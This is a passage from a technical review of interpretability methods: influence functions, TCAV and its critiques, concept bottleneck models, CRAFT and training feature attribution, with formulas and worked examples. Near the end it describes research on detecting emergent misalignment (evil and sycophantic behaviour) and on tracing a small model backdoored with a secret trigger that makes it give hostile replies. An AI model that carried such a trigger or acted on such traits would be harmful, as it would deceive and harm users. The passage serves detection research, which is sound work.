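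The more typical examples also affect the model less. Barshan and colleagues removed one image from a digit classifier's training set and retrained the classifier. Its parameters changed about ten times as much when they removed the image ranked highest by ordinary influence as when they removed the one ranked highest by relative influence. Users therefore have to choose between examples that strongly affected the model and examples that are specific to the prediction. The specific ones look more like reasons, but Barshan and colleagues leave it to others to test whether they help people understand the model.

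Someone who has only the trained network can compute a saliency map, but computing influence scores also requires the training data. A hospital that can compute these scores from its patients' X-rays may still be unable to show those X-rays to the person whose diagnosis they influenced.

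## What do concept activation vectors add, and where do they fail?

TCAV, the method of Kim and colleagues, can be used to test whether a network recognises zebras by their stripes. It requires the trained network, some zebra photographs, a few dozen pictures of stripes and some random photographs. The user doesn't need the training data and doesn't have to interpret any maps.

Kim and colleagues object to saliency maps on three grounds. The maps show which pixels mattered, but people think in terms such as "striped" or "curly". Each map covers only one photograph. Users also cannot choose what to test. A person who wants to know whether a network associates aprons with women can only look at maps for photographs of aprons and hope to find the answer there.

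The case against training examples as explanations is much weaker. An influence score also concerns a single prediction, but Kim and colleagues cite Koh and Liang as evidence that examples help experts and non-experts work with a model. TCAV itself uses examples to define a concept.

### From pictures to a score

The user picks a layer and runs the network on two sets of pictures, one showing the concept and one chosen at random. A linear classifier then learns to separate the layer's two groups of activations with a flat boundary. The *concept activation vector* (CAV), written $v_C$, is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing toward the concept's side.

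Let $f(x)$ be the layer's activations for a photograph $x$, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns activations into the score of class $k$. The *conceptual sensitivity* is the slope of the class score in the concept's direction:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k\big(f(x) + \epsilon v_C\big) - h_k\big(f(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which this slope is positive:

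$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is a set of photographs of class $k$. Suppose the layer has only two activations, the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four zebra photographs:

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Slope towards "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |
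| 4 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.14 |

Each slope is the dot product of the gradient and the vector. For the third photograph, the slope is −1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2. Three of the four slopes are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Even a small effect can pass, because with 500 runs an average of 0.52 can differ significantly from 0.5.

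Researchers can also replace the random photographs with pictures of a contrasting concept. For instance, a vector that separates brown hair from black hair shows which of the two matters more to the model's prediction of a class. Kim and colleagues used such relative vectors in many of their experiments, including the one on zebras, where they compared stripes with other textures.

Many of the results matched common sense. The concept "red" mattered for fire engines, and "Siberian husky" mattered for dogsleds. Other results revealed biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. For dumbbells, the most important of the tested concepts was "arms". This fits earlier images, made by maximising a unit's activation, that showed dumbbells with an arm attached.

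### Testing TCAV against captions

These results are plausible, but that doesn't show that they describe the network faithfully. Kim and colleagues therefore built a dataset that let them find out what a network relied on. It contained photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written at the bottom. They trained four networks on versions of the dataset with different shares of wrong captions. In one version, 30% of the photographs had a random word such as "rabbit" in place of the correct one.

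A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To see which it had learned, Kim and colleagues measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been able to use the picture. They then computed TCAV scores for a picture concept, defined with ordinary photographs of the class, and a caption concept, defined with captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

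The scores followed the accuracy closely. All four networks still recognised cabs without captions, and the picture concept scored high for cabs in all four. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the picture concept's score rose with the share of wrong captions in training.

Kim and colleagues then asked 50 people to answer the same question using saliency maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Each person saw maps for one of two networks, one trained with only correct captions and the other with only wrong ones. For each class and method, participants looked at four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

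The experiment supports TCAV's accuracy when the user already knows which concepts to compare. It doesn't show that people understand TCAV scores better than maps, because no participant saw a TCAV score. The experiment also left out Grad-CAM, which helped people most with the husky and wolf backgrounds in the study by Colin and colleagues.

### A medical case

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors base the grade on signs such as small aneurysms and scars from laser treatment, so the researchers used these signs as the concepts.

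For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that points to grade 2 had a relatively high score, which may explain why the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would want to tell the network to give this sign less weight at grade 1.

This explanation is more specific than a highlighted region, but the only evidence for it is that a score matches a pattern of errors. Confirming it would require reducing the network's reliance on the aneurysms and checking whether the errors became less frequent.

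### A small step, and only its sign

TCAV replaces the pixels of a saliency map with a concept, but it still uses a gradient. It measures how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly towards "striped", not how it would change if the zebra lost its stripes. Saturation is therefore a problem for TCAV as well as for saliency maps, because the gradient is zero once more stripes no longer raise the score.

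TCAV counts a zero slope the same as a negative one. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a score of 0 can therefore mean either that a concept always counts against the class or that it has no effect. If the model were saturated on every zebra photograph, so that every slope was zero, a user would read the score of 0 as evidence that stripes make "zebra" less likely.

The score also doesn't depend on the size of the slopes. If the slope for the third photograph were −20 instead of −0.2, the average slope would fall from about 0.34 to −4.6, but the TCAV score would still be 0.75. A score of 0.9 for "striped" and 0.8 for "grass" therefore doesn't mean that stripes matter more, since grass might change the zebra score ten times as much. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could include size, but they chose the share of positive slopes because it is easy to interpret.

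Counting signs makes the score unstable as well. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), Wenkmann and Garreau describe a user who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, only because the random photographs were different. They prove that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random photographs, and they confirm this on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stopped falling as $N$ grew. They attribute this to photographs whose slope is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector can still flip the sign.

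The four zebras show how much a small change can matter. Turning the vector by about 13 degrees, to (0.40, 0.92), makes the third slope positive and raises the score from 0.75 to 1. Schnoor and colleagues replace the count of signs with a smooth vote:

$$\text{TCAV}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S_{C,k}(x)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. A photograph with a large positive slope still counts as almost 1, but one with a slope near zero counts as about 0.5.

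| | Vector (0.6, 0.8) | Vector (0.40, 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 0.6, 0.8, −0.2, 0.14 | 0.40, 0.92, 0.06, 0.02 |
| TCAV score | 0.75 | 1 |
| Smooth score with $\alpha = 5$ | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The two papers differ on how to use a limited number of random photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing them among several runs and averaging the TCAV scores, because the variance of the average falls as the number of runs grows. Schnoor and colleagues recommend training a single vector on all of them and using the smooth score. Assuming normally distributed vectors, they prove that for one choice of $\alpha$ this score has the same mean as the average over several runs and no larger variance. This does not contradict the finding that more photographs alone fail to stabilise the original score, because Schnoor and colleagues also change the score.

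### Does the vector stand for the concept?

A repeatable score can still measure something other than the concept it is named after, because the classifier that produces the vector may use any difference between the two sets of pictures. If the pictures of stripes are close-ups of fabric and the random photographs show whole scenes, the vector may partly represent "close-up".

Kim and colleagues found that a vector can reflect such associations. When they ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the pictures of chief executives contained suits. Pictures of women in neckties ranked first for a "model women" vector. They suggest using these rankings to look for biases in the pictures that define a concept.

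In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of pictures affects a concept's vector. They trained vectors for the same 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. They computed the cosine between the two vectors for each concept, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was below 0.1, although most of the vectors distinguished their concept well in the collection they were trained on.

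One possible reason is that the collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of those from ADE20k. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing pictures similar to the network's training data. They compared directions here, not TCAV scores, and two nearly perpendicular vectors can give similar scores or very different ones. In the four-zebra example, the vector (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the original and scores 0.5 instead of 0.75.

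Other concept methods had the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of concepts to a network's predictions. For the same network, the top concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink when the concepts came from the ADE20k dataset, but were a plaything and a road when they came from Pascal. These explanations therefore partly describe the dataset that supplied the concepts.

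Concepts that occur together cause another problem. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a vector *entangled* if it also responds to a concept other than the one in its label. Suppose the first activation in the example responds to stripes and the second to strong contrast. The vector (0.6, 0.8) then mixes the two, because striped things usually have strong contrast. If the network uses only contrast, the gradient is (0, 1) for every zebra. The slope along the vector is then always 0.8, so "striped" gets a TCAV score of 1 even though the network ignores stripes.

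Nicolson and colleagues found that entanglement made explanations of a skin cancer classifier impossible to interpret, and that a vector's meaning depended heavily on the choice of negative pictures. A vector can also depend on position, representing "stripes on the right" rather than stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts and checking whether a vector depends on position before relying on a score.

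Nicolson and colleagues also show that vectors from different layers can have different effects. Suppose a ReLU connects an activation in one layer to an activation in the next, and three images give the earlier activation values of 2, −0.5 and −3. Adding 1 to the earlier activation raises the later one by 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively, so no fixed change to the later activation reproduces this effect for all three images. A TCAV score therefore describes one layer, and the researchers advise computing it for several.

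### Crediting a mark the network never saw

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested how correlated concepts affect TCAV when the right answer is known. They trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions and added the mark of a microscope lens to 40% of the melanoma photographs, so that the network learned to use the mark as a shortcut. None of the training photographs had a timestamp. They then examined the network with sets of photographs in which a timestamp and the lens mark appeared together increasingly often.

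They measured each concept's importance as the distance of its TCAV score from 0.5. For each set of photographs, they then calculated the timestamp's share of the total importance of nine such marks and nine diagnoses. The share should have been zero, but it ranged from 0.5% to 11% across the sets, even though the network never changed.

A property of the network should not change this much when only the test photographs change. The network could be slightly sensitive to timestamps even though its training data had none, because a network can react to patterns it was not trained on. But someone looking for shortcuts could wrongly conclude from this result that the network had learned to use timestamps.

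Rane and colleagues propose analysing all the concepts together. Their method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, and it assigns variation that several concepts share to the strongest of them. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation to the timestamp. Assigning shared variation to the strongest concept reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a weaker concept that the network uses, so Rane and colleagues advise confirming the results with separate tests.

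In one such case, ICON identified a patient's sex as the main concept behind a network's predictions of binge drinking from brain scans. The network was 60.0% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 53.3% after the researchers retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated. This is stronger evidence than a score alone, because the researchers removed the suspected shortcut and measured the effect.

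### Concepts that no flat boundary separates

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that training a network to separate classes gives no reason to expect this. Suppose that a layer places four kinds of animal at the corners of a square:

| Animal | Activations | Striped? |
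|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (1, 1) | yes |
| Tiger | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the network can recognise all four animals. But no straight line has zebras and tigers on one side and lions and cows on the other. A common shortcut for finding the vector is to subtract the average of the unstriped examples from the average of the striped ones. Here that gives (0, 0), which has no direction, even though the layer distinguishes striped animals from unstriped ones.

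Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region, which may consist of several separate clusters. They compare how close an activation vector $a$ is to the examples with the concept and to those without it:

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_n^{-})$$

Here $a_n^{+}$ and $a_n^{-}$ are the activations of the examples with and without the concept, and $\kappa$ is a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. If $\kappa = e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two points, the result is about 0.48 at the zebra and tiger corners and −0.48 at the other two. In practice, a classifier with a curved boundary does the same job with less computation.

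Their *TCAR score* is the share of a class's images whose activations lie in the region. On three datasets, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared this score and the TCAV score with the share of each class's images that people had labelled as showing the concept. The table gives the correlations.

| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
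| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

They conclude that TCAR describes the association between classes and concepts more faithfully. The curved regions solve the problem of separating the examples, and TCAR does show better which concepts a class's images contain, as far as the layer encodes them. But unlike TCAV, TCAR never uses the class score, so it cannot show whether a concept affects the prediction. If a layer encodes stripes in every zebra image and the later layers don't use them, "striped" still gets a TCAR score of 1. A TCAV score that correctly showed no effect would do worse in this comparison.

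### Building the concepts into the network

A *concept bottleneck model* avoids the search for a direction, because its training includes the concepts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, write it as

$$\hat{y} = f\big(g(x)\big)$$

where $g$ predicts a value for each concept from the image and $f$ predicts the class from those values alone. For a bird, $g$ might predict a brown crown and pointed wings, and $f$ would use these to name the species. A user who notices a wrong concept can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

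If $f$ is a single linear layer, it also divides the class score exactly among the concepts, much as a class activation map divides it among regions. In one example from Furby and colleagues, 38 concepts contributed to the prediction "Baltimore oriole", and the largest contribution, from white upper parts, was only 6%.

The division is exact, but the concept values may not mean what their names suggest. Furby and colleagues trained such models on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. Their most accurate version predicted about 97% of the concept labels correctly. They used saliency methods, mainly layer-wise relevance propagation, to trace the concept predictions back to the pixels. The maps for a concept such as crown colour usually covered the whole bird. The brightest point was on average about 100 pixels from the named part, in images 299 pixels wide.

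They think the labels are partly the cause. Every bird of a species had the same concept labels, even though male and female mallards, for example, look different. A network could therefore predict "brown crown" by recognising the species from the whole bird. The maps have their own weaknesses, but a model that had learned crown colour separately would be unlikely to produce maps like these.

Concept values can also carry information beyond what their names describe. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this *leakage* as a threat to interpretation and to a user's ability to correct the model. Suppose two equally common species have identical concept labels. A classifier given only the true concepts can get at most 50% of these birds right. If a bottleneck model gets 80% right, its concept values must contain other information that helps distinguish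 the species. For example, "brown wings" might be 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by this surplus:

$$\Lambda = \max\big(\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{best accuracy possible with the true concepts},\; 0\big)$$

In the example, the surplus is 30 percentage points. If a user sets "brown wings" to exactly 1 for both species, the difference between them disappears and the accuracy falls back to 50%, so correcting a concept can make the predictions worse. A surplus of zero does not rule out leakage, because the extra information may only be compensating for wrongly predicted concepts.

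Researchers still disagree about how harmful leakage is. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends it, and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats some of it as benign. Leaked information can make a model more accurate when its list of concepts is too short. But a user who reads "brown wings: 0.97" as an explanation cannot tell that the last digit helps to identify the species.

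### Concepts that nobody names

TCAV cannot reveal a concept the user has not thought of. If a network recognises zebras by dry grass and the user tests only "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged", the scores will not show that the network relies on grass. In the study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, the participants who rejected the faulty dog classifier were those who had both TCAV scores and a warning about possible cues.

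Individual TCAV scores also don't show whether the chosen concepts leave anything unexplained. ICON measures how much of the variation in a network's output remains unexplained. Rane and colleagues applied it to a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. Actual age accounted for about 77% of the variation in the network's estimates, and 30 other named concepts together accounted for less than 1%. The remaining 22% or so may come from concepts missing from the list or from listed concepts that affect the estimate non-linearly, and ICON can't distinguish between the two.

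Testing more concepts helps only up to a point, because people have to be able to use the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in a photograph and to predict which of four classes a network would choose. With a list of eight concepts, participants recognised 72% of those present. With 32 concepts, they recognised 57% and took more than twice as long. They predicted the network's choice correctly in about 64% of cases regardless of how long the list was, compared with 60% for people who saw example images instead.

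Some methods search for concepts automatically. One of the best known, Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) from 2019, cuts a class's photographs into segments and groups the segments that produce similar activations. Each group serves as a concept and receives a TCAV score. For zebras, one group might contain patches of striped coat and another patches of grass, so the user could discover that grass affects the prediction without suspecting it first.

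Wenkmann and Garreau list ACE among the methods that adapt the TCAV score to concepts found without a user's labels. They did not test how reliably ACE finds concepts, but a score that counts signs would remain sensitive to borderline photographs however the concept was found. ACE also doesn't name its groups of patches, so the user still has to work out what the patches in each group have in common.

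## Can pixels, training examples and concepts be joined in one explanation?

Saliency maps and influential training photographs do not identify which feature mattered, and a TCAV score does not show where the concept appears in the photograph or which data the network learned it from. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps by combining the methods, usually two at a time.

Most combinations use an attribution method to explain a number taken from another explanation, rather than the class score. That number might be how strongly a layer responds to "striped" or how much a training photograph helped a prediction. The result is more specific than either explanation alone, but errors in both calculations carry over to it.

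### Where in the photograph is the concept?

Crabbé and van der Schaar make a saliency map for a concept by replacing the class score with their concept density $\rho$. This is positive when a photograph's activations lie closer to the examples with the concept than to those without it. With plain gradients, the map would be

$$M_i = \frac{\partial\, \rho\big(f(x)\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $f(x)$ is the layer's activations and $x_i$ is one pixel value. Their experiments used Integrated Gradients instead.

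Like the TCAR score, such a map concerns how the network detects a concept, not whether the concept affects the class score.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the concept maps by measuring how strongly they correlate with one another and with ordinary Integrated Gradients maps for the class. On digits, heartbeats and birds, the correlations with the ordinary maps were below 0.25 in absolute value. Most pairs of concept maps were also weakly correlated. The maps for "loop" and "curvature" in digits were an exception at 0.71, which makes sense because both concepts involve curved strokes. But maps of unrelated noise would also correlate weakly, and the test does not check whether a map highlights the right part of the image.

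Crabbé and van der Schaar also ran an experiment where the correct answer was known. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer using age, a blood test, the tumour's stage and two Gleason scores, which describe the tumour tissue. Doctors work out a grade from 1 to 5 from the Gleason scores alone, and the network never received this grade. When they treated each grade as a concept, their method correctly ranked the Gleason scores as the most important inputs for detecting it.

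Photographs of birds have no such formula, but people have marked where each body part is. In Furby and colleagues' concept bottleneck models, the concept maps from layer-wise relevance propagation often missed the named part. The plain gradient missed by about as much, and Integrated Gradients by about a third more. In a photograph of a wren, the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" looked much the same.

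A map that misses the crown may be inaccurate, or it may correctly show that the network infers "brown crown" from the rest of the bird. The combined explanation cannot distinguish these cases. All three methods missed by a wide margin, which suggests that the cause is the network rather than the maps, but the methods all pass signals backwards through the same layers and may share some errors.

### Finding the concepts as well as their locations

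*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) does not require the user to choose the concepts. It takes random crops from photographs that the network assigned to a class, including those it misclassified. ACE instead uses image segments and fills the area around each one with a fixed value, which can distort the activations.

They then put the crops' activations into a matrix $A$, with one row per crop, and split it into two smaller matrices:

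$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one concept, and $U$ gives the amount of each concept in each crop. No entry may be negative, so concepts in a crop cannot cancel each other out. Suppose "stripes" has the direction (2, 0, 1) and "grass" has (0, 1, 1). A crop with activations (4, 1, 3) then contains two parts stripes and one part grass. In ACE, by contrast, each segment belongs to a single concept.

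To measure a concept's importance, Fel and colleagues multiply the amount of every concept by its own random number between 0 and 1 and record how the class score $Y$ varies. The *total Sobol index* of concept $i$ is the share of this variance that remains, on average, when the random numbers $M_{\sim i}$ for all the other concepts are fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

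If the class score is the sum of the three activations, stripes contribute 6 to the crop's score and grass contributes 2. Variance grows with the square of the contribution, so the indices are 36/40 = 0.9 for stripes and 4/40 = 0.1 for grass.

The index also works under saturation, because it uses large changes. In the earlier example $S = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the gradient at (1, 1) is zero, but each input has a total Sobol index of 0.6. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction between the inputs. In a test on more than 100,000 images, Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the activations in order of importance. The class score fell faster when they ordered the concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score.

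The last step locates each concept in a photograph. The amounts in $U$ come from an optimisation, so there is no explicit formula to differentiate. Fel and colleagues differentiate the conditions the best solution must satisfy, much as influence functions differentiate the condition that the training loss has zero slope. This gives the effect of the activations on each amount, and backpropagation extends this to the pixels.

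In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT traced this to two concepts in different parts of the picture. Fel and colleagues called one "dirt" and the other "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow. These names are their interpretation of the image crops, so the user still has to interpret each concept.

Fel and colleagues then repeated Colin and colleagues' user study, using concepts instead of saliency maps. The table gives people's average accuracy at predicting the network's answers.

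| Explanation shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Best saliency map for the task | 82% | 85% | 60% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 94% | 86% | 52% |

The combination clearly did better than either part for huskies and wolves, but for leaves it was only about one point ahead of the best saliency map. The foxes are the most informative case, because Colin and colleagues' results suggested that people failed there because they did not know what to look for in the highlighted regions. CRAFT was designed to supply that knowledge, yet people did worse with it than with no explanation. Either its concepts did not capture the difference between the two foxes, or people could not recognise that difference in the crops.

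Some concepts mix several things. Fel and colleagues split these by taking the 10% of crops that contain the most of a concept and repeating the factorisation at an earlier layer. They then asked people to find the odd one out among five crops. The 37 non-experts succeeded 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the narrower ones. The 36 experts improved from 70% to 75%, which could be due to chance.

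### Which part of a training photograph mattered?

Koh and Liang had derived how each pixel of a training image affects the loss on a test image, but they used the result to tamper with training data. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use a similar derivative to explain predictions. They first score each training photograph $z$ by the cosine between two gradients with respect to the parameters:

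$$S(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, \nabla L(z)}{\lVert \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}) \rVert \; \lVert \nabla L(z) \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if training on the two photographs would push the parameters in the same direction, and −1 if in opposite directions. Bacha and George then differentiate this score with respect to the pixels of the training photograph, and average the result over noisy copies as in SmoothGrad.

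They also tried influence functions, which mostly returned outliers. The cosine gives nearly the same ranking as relative influence with very strong damping, so it avoids outliers in a similar way. But it leaves out the curvature, so it ignores how much a parameter change would raise the loss on the other training examples.

A small linear model shows what such a method should find. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, but $x_2$ is zero in every training example except one, which has the input (0, 2) and the target 2. With a penalty of 1 on the squared weights, the model predicts 2.4 for the test input (0, 3). This prediction comes entirely from the second feature of that one example, because no other example has information about $x_2$. An influence score would identify the example, and training feature attribution also identifies the feature.

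For photographs, the map depends on the test image. Bacha and George found that, in a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test photograph showed a person and the dog when the test photograph showed a dog.

They tested the maps on CIFAR-10 with 50 test images and 20 helpful training images for each. They kept only some of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the result for one step. The table gives the average change in the test loss.

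| Pixels kept | Highest-ranked pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 40% | −0.052 | +0.050 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

Keeping the highest-ranked pixels helped more than keeping random ones, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60%. However, keeping 40% of the pixels helped less than keeping 10%, so blanking part of an image seems to have its own effect. One training step is a much weaker test than retraining the network without the highlighted region.

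The most convincing case involves something missing from the test photograph. Bacha and George trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The training photographs of sheep had a red square in the corner, so the network learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without it for cows. In one such photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, because a map of the test image cannot mark a missing square. The most influential training photographs showed sheep with the square, and their maps highlighted the square.

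In a further experiment, they varied the share of dog photographs with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. The maps concentrated more on the patch as the network came to rely on it. Part of this increase may occur simply because more of the top-ranked photographs contain a patch when more of the training photographs do. A stricter test would include networks that are trained on photographs with the patch but don't use it, because saliency maps of test images have highlighted such unused cues before.

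The map explains the cosine score, not how training on the photograph actually affected the prediction. If the score selects the wrong photograph, the map will show what produced that mistake and will look as specific as it would for the right one.

### Which training data strengthened a concept?

Influence scores for language models usually concern one output, and often favour training texts with similar wording. But someone who asks why a model flatters its users is asking about a behaviour that can take many forms. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replace the test loss with the activation of a concept. If $v$ is the concept's direction and $a(x)$ is a layer's activations for a text $x$, the score is

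$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta \big( v \cdot a(x) \big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Under this sign convention, a positive score means that giving the training example $z$ more weight would strengthen the concept in $x$. EK-FAC approximates the inverse Hessian. The method still needs test texts, and Kowal and colleagues use the model's own responses that show the behaviour most strongly.

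They also derive two faster methods by replacing the Hessian and other terms with the identity matrix and simplifying further. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian.

| Method | What it estimates for a training example | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | its effect on the loss for test responses | 1,161 |
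| Concept Influence | its effect on the concept's activation | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | how much more it expresses the concept than the model's own response does | 142 |
| Vector filter | how strongly it expresses the concept | 57 |

Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were.

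For the "evil" trait in the smaller model, Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, with almost the same amount of computation. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on all of them. Projection difference, which needs less computation, was best at reducing sycophancy on two datasets. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes.

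Any fault in the vector also affects the ranking. For example, if the "evil" direction also responded to swearing, texts with swearing would rank too high. The retraining test guards against this because the language model that rated the answers did not use the vector.

It's less clear that the influence calculation is always worth the computation. In a test on real conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, full fine-tuning raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result. A model trained on the 5% of the data it ranked safest still scored 67 for following instructions, but only 0.8 for "evil". The filter only detects the concept in the training texts and does not estimate how they affect the model. That may be enough when harmful texts resemble the behaviour they cause, but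 the filter could miss those that don't, such as wrong answers to maths problems.

Concept Influence can also use concepts that nobody has named. Kowal and colleagues trained a language model of 33 million parameters to give hostile replies whenever a secret trigger appeared. They compared the model's internal features before and after this training, picked out the new features, and ranked the training texts by their influence on those features. The texts with the trigger ranked near the top, with an average precision of up to about 0.95, although the method had no information about the trigger. This addresses one of TCAV's main limits, but it has only been shown here in a very small model with an artificial fault.

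### Tracing one component to its training data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) apply influence functions to individual parts of a language model called *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". This is a function inside the network rather than a concept chosen by a user, but the calculation is similar. The number to explain is how strongly the head promotes the correct continuation in random sequences that repeat, and the gradients and Hessian cover only the head's parameters.

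Chen and colleagues used models with 14 to 160 million parameters and scored every training sequence from the period when the head formed, about a million for the smallest model. They then repeated the training with the same random seeds and data order, but either ignored the highest-scoring sequences, up to about 10% of the total, or added copies of them. Ignoring these sequences delayed the head's formation, and adding copies sped it up. The same changes to random sequences had almost no effect.

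Many of the top sequences were highly repetitive text, such as typesetting code, database entries and meaningless repeated strings. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract patterns from these sequences and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the head's score by 10% to 16% in the four models. For the largest model, text based on the smallest model worked better than text based on the largest model itself.

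These interventions are stronger evidence than a ranking alone, but they support only a claim about how fast the head forms. No small set of texts was necessary for it to form, since it eventually reached a similar score with or without the selected sequences. It also kept developing when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the data during part of the run.

The interventions also changed the models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text. This ability rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads, which fits the theory that the heads support it. But repetitive text could improve both separately, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. Their scores also leave out indirect effects, such as when a text strengthens an earlier head that the induction head depends on.

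Tracing one head took 11.6 hours on a graphics processor for the smallest model and 384 hours for a model with seven billion parameters. Chen and colleagues did not retrain the larger models, so they checked the rankings for those models only by reading the top texts.

### Using influence to improve a concept's direction

Influence scores can also help to define a concept in the first place. *Activation steering* shifts a language model's activations while it writes, so that a concept appears more or less often. The shift usually comes from averages over example texts, which count weak and strong examples of the concept equally. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, weight the examples by their influence on the concept instead:

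$$w_m = \frac{e^{\hat{\mathcal{I}}_m/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\hat{\mathcal{I}}_k/\tau}}$$

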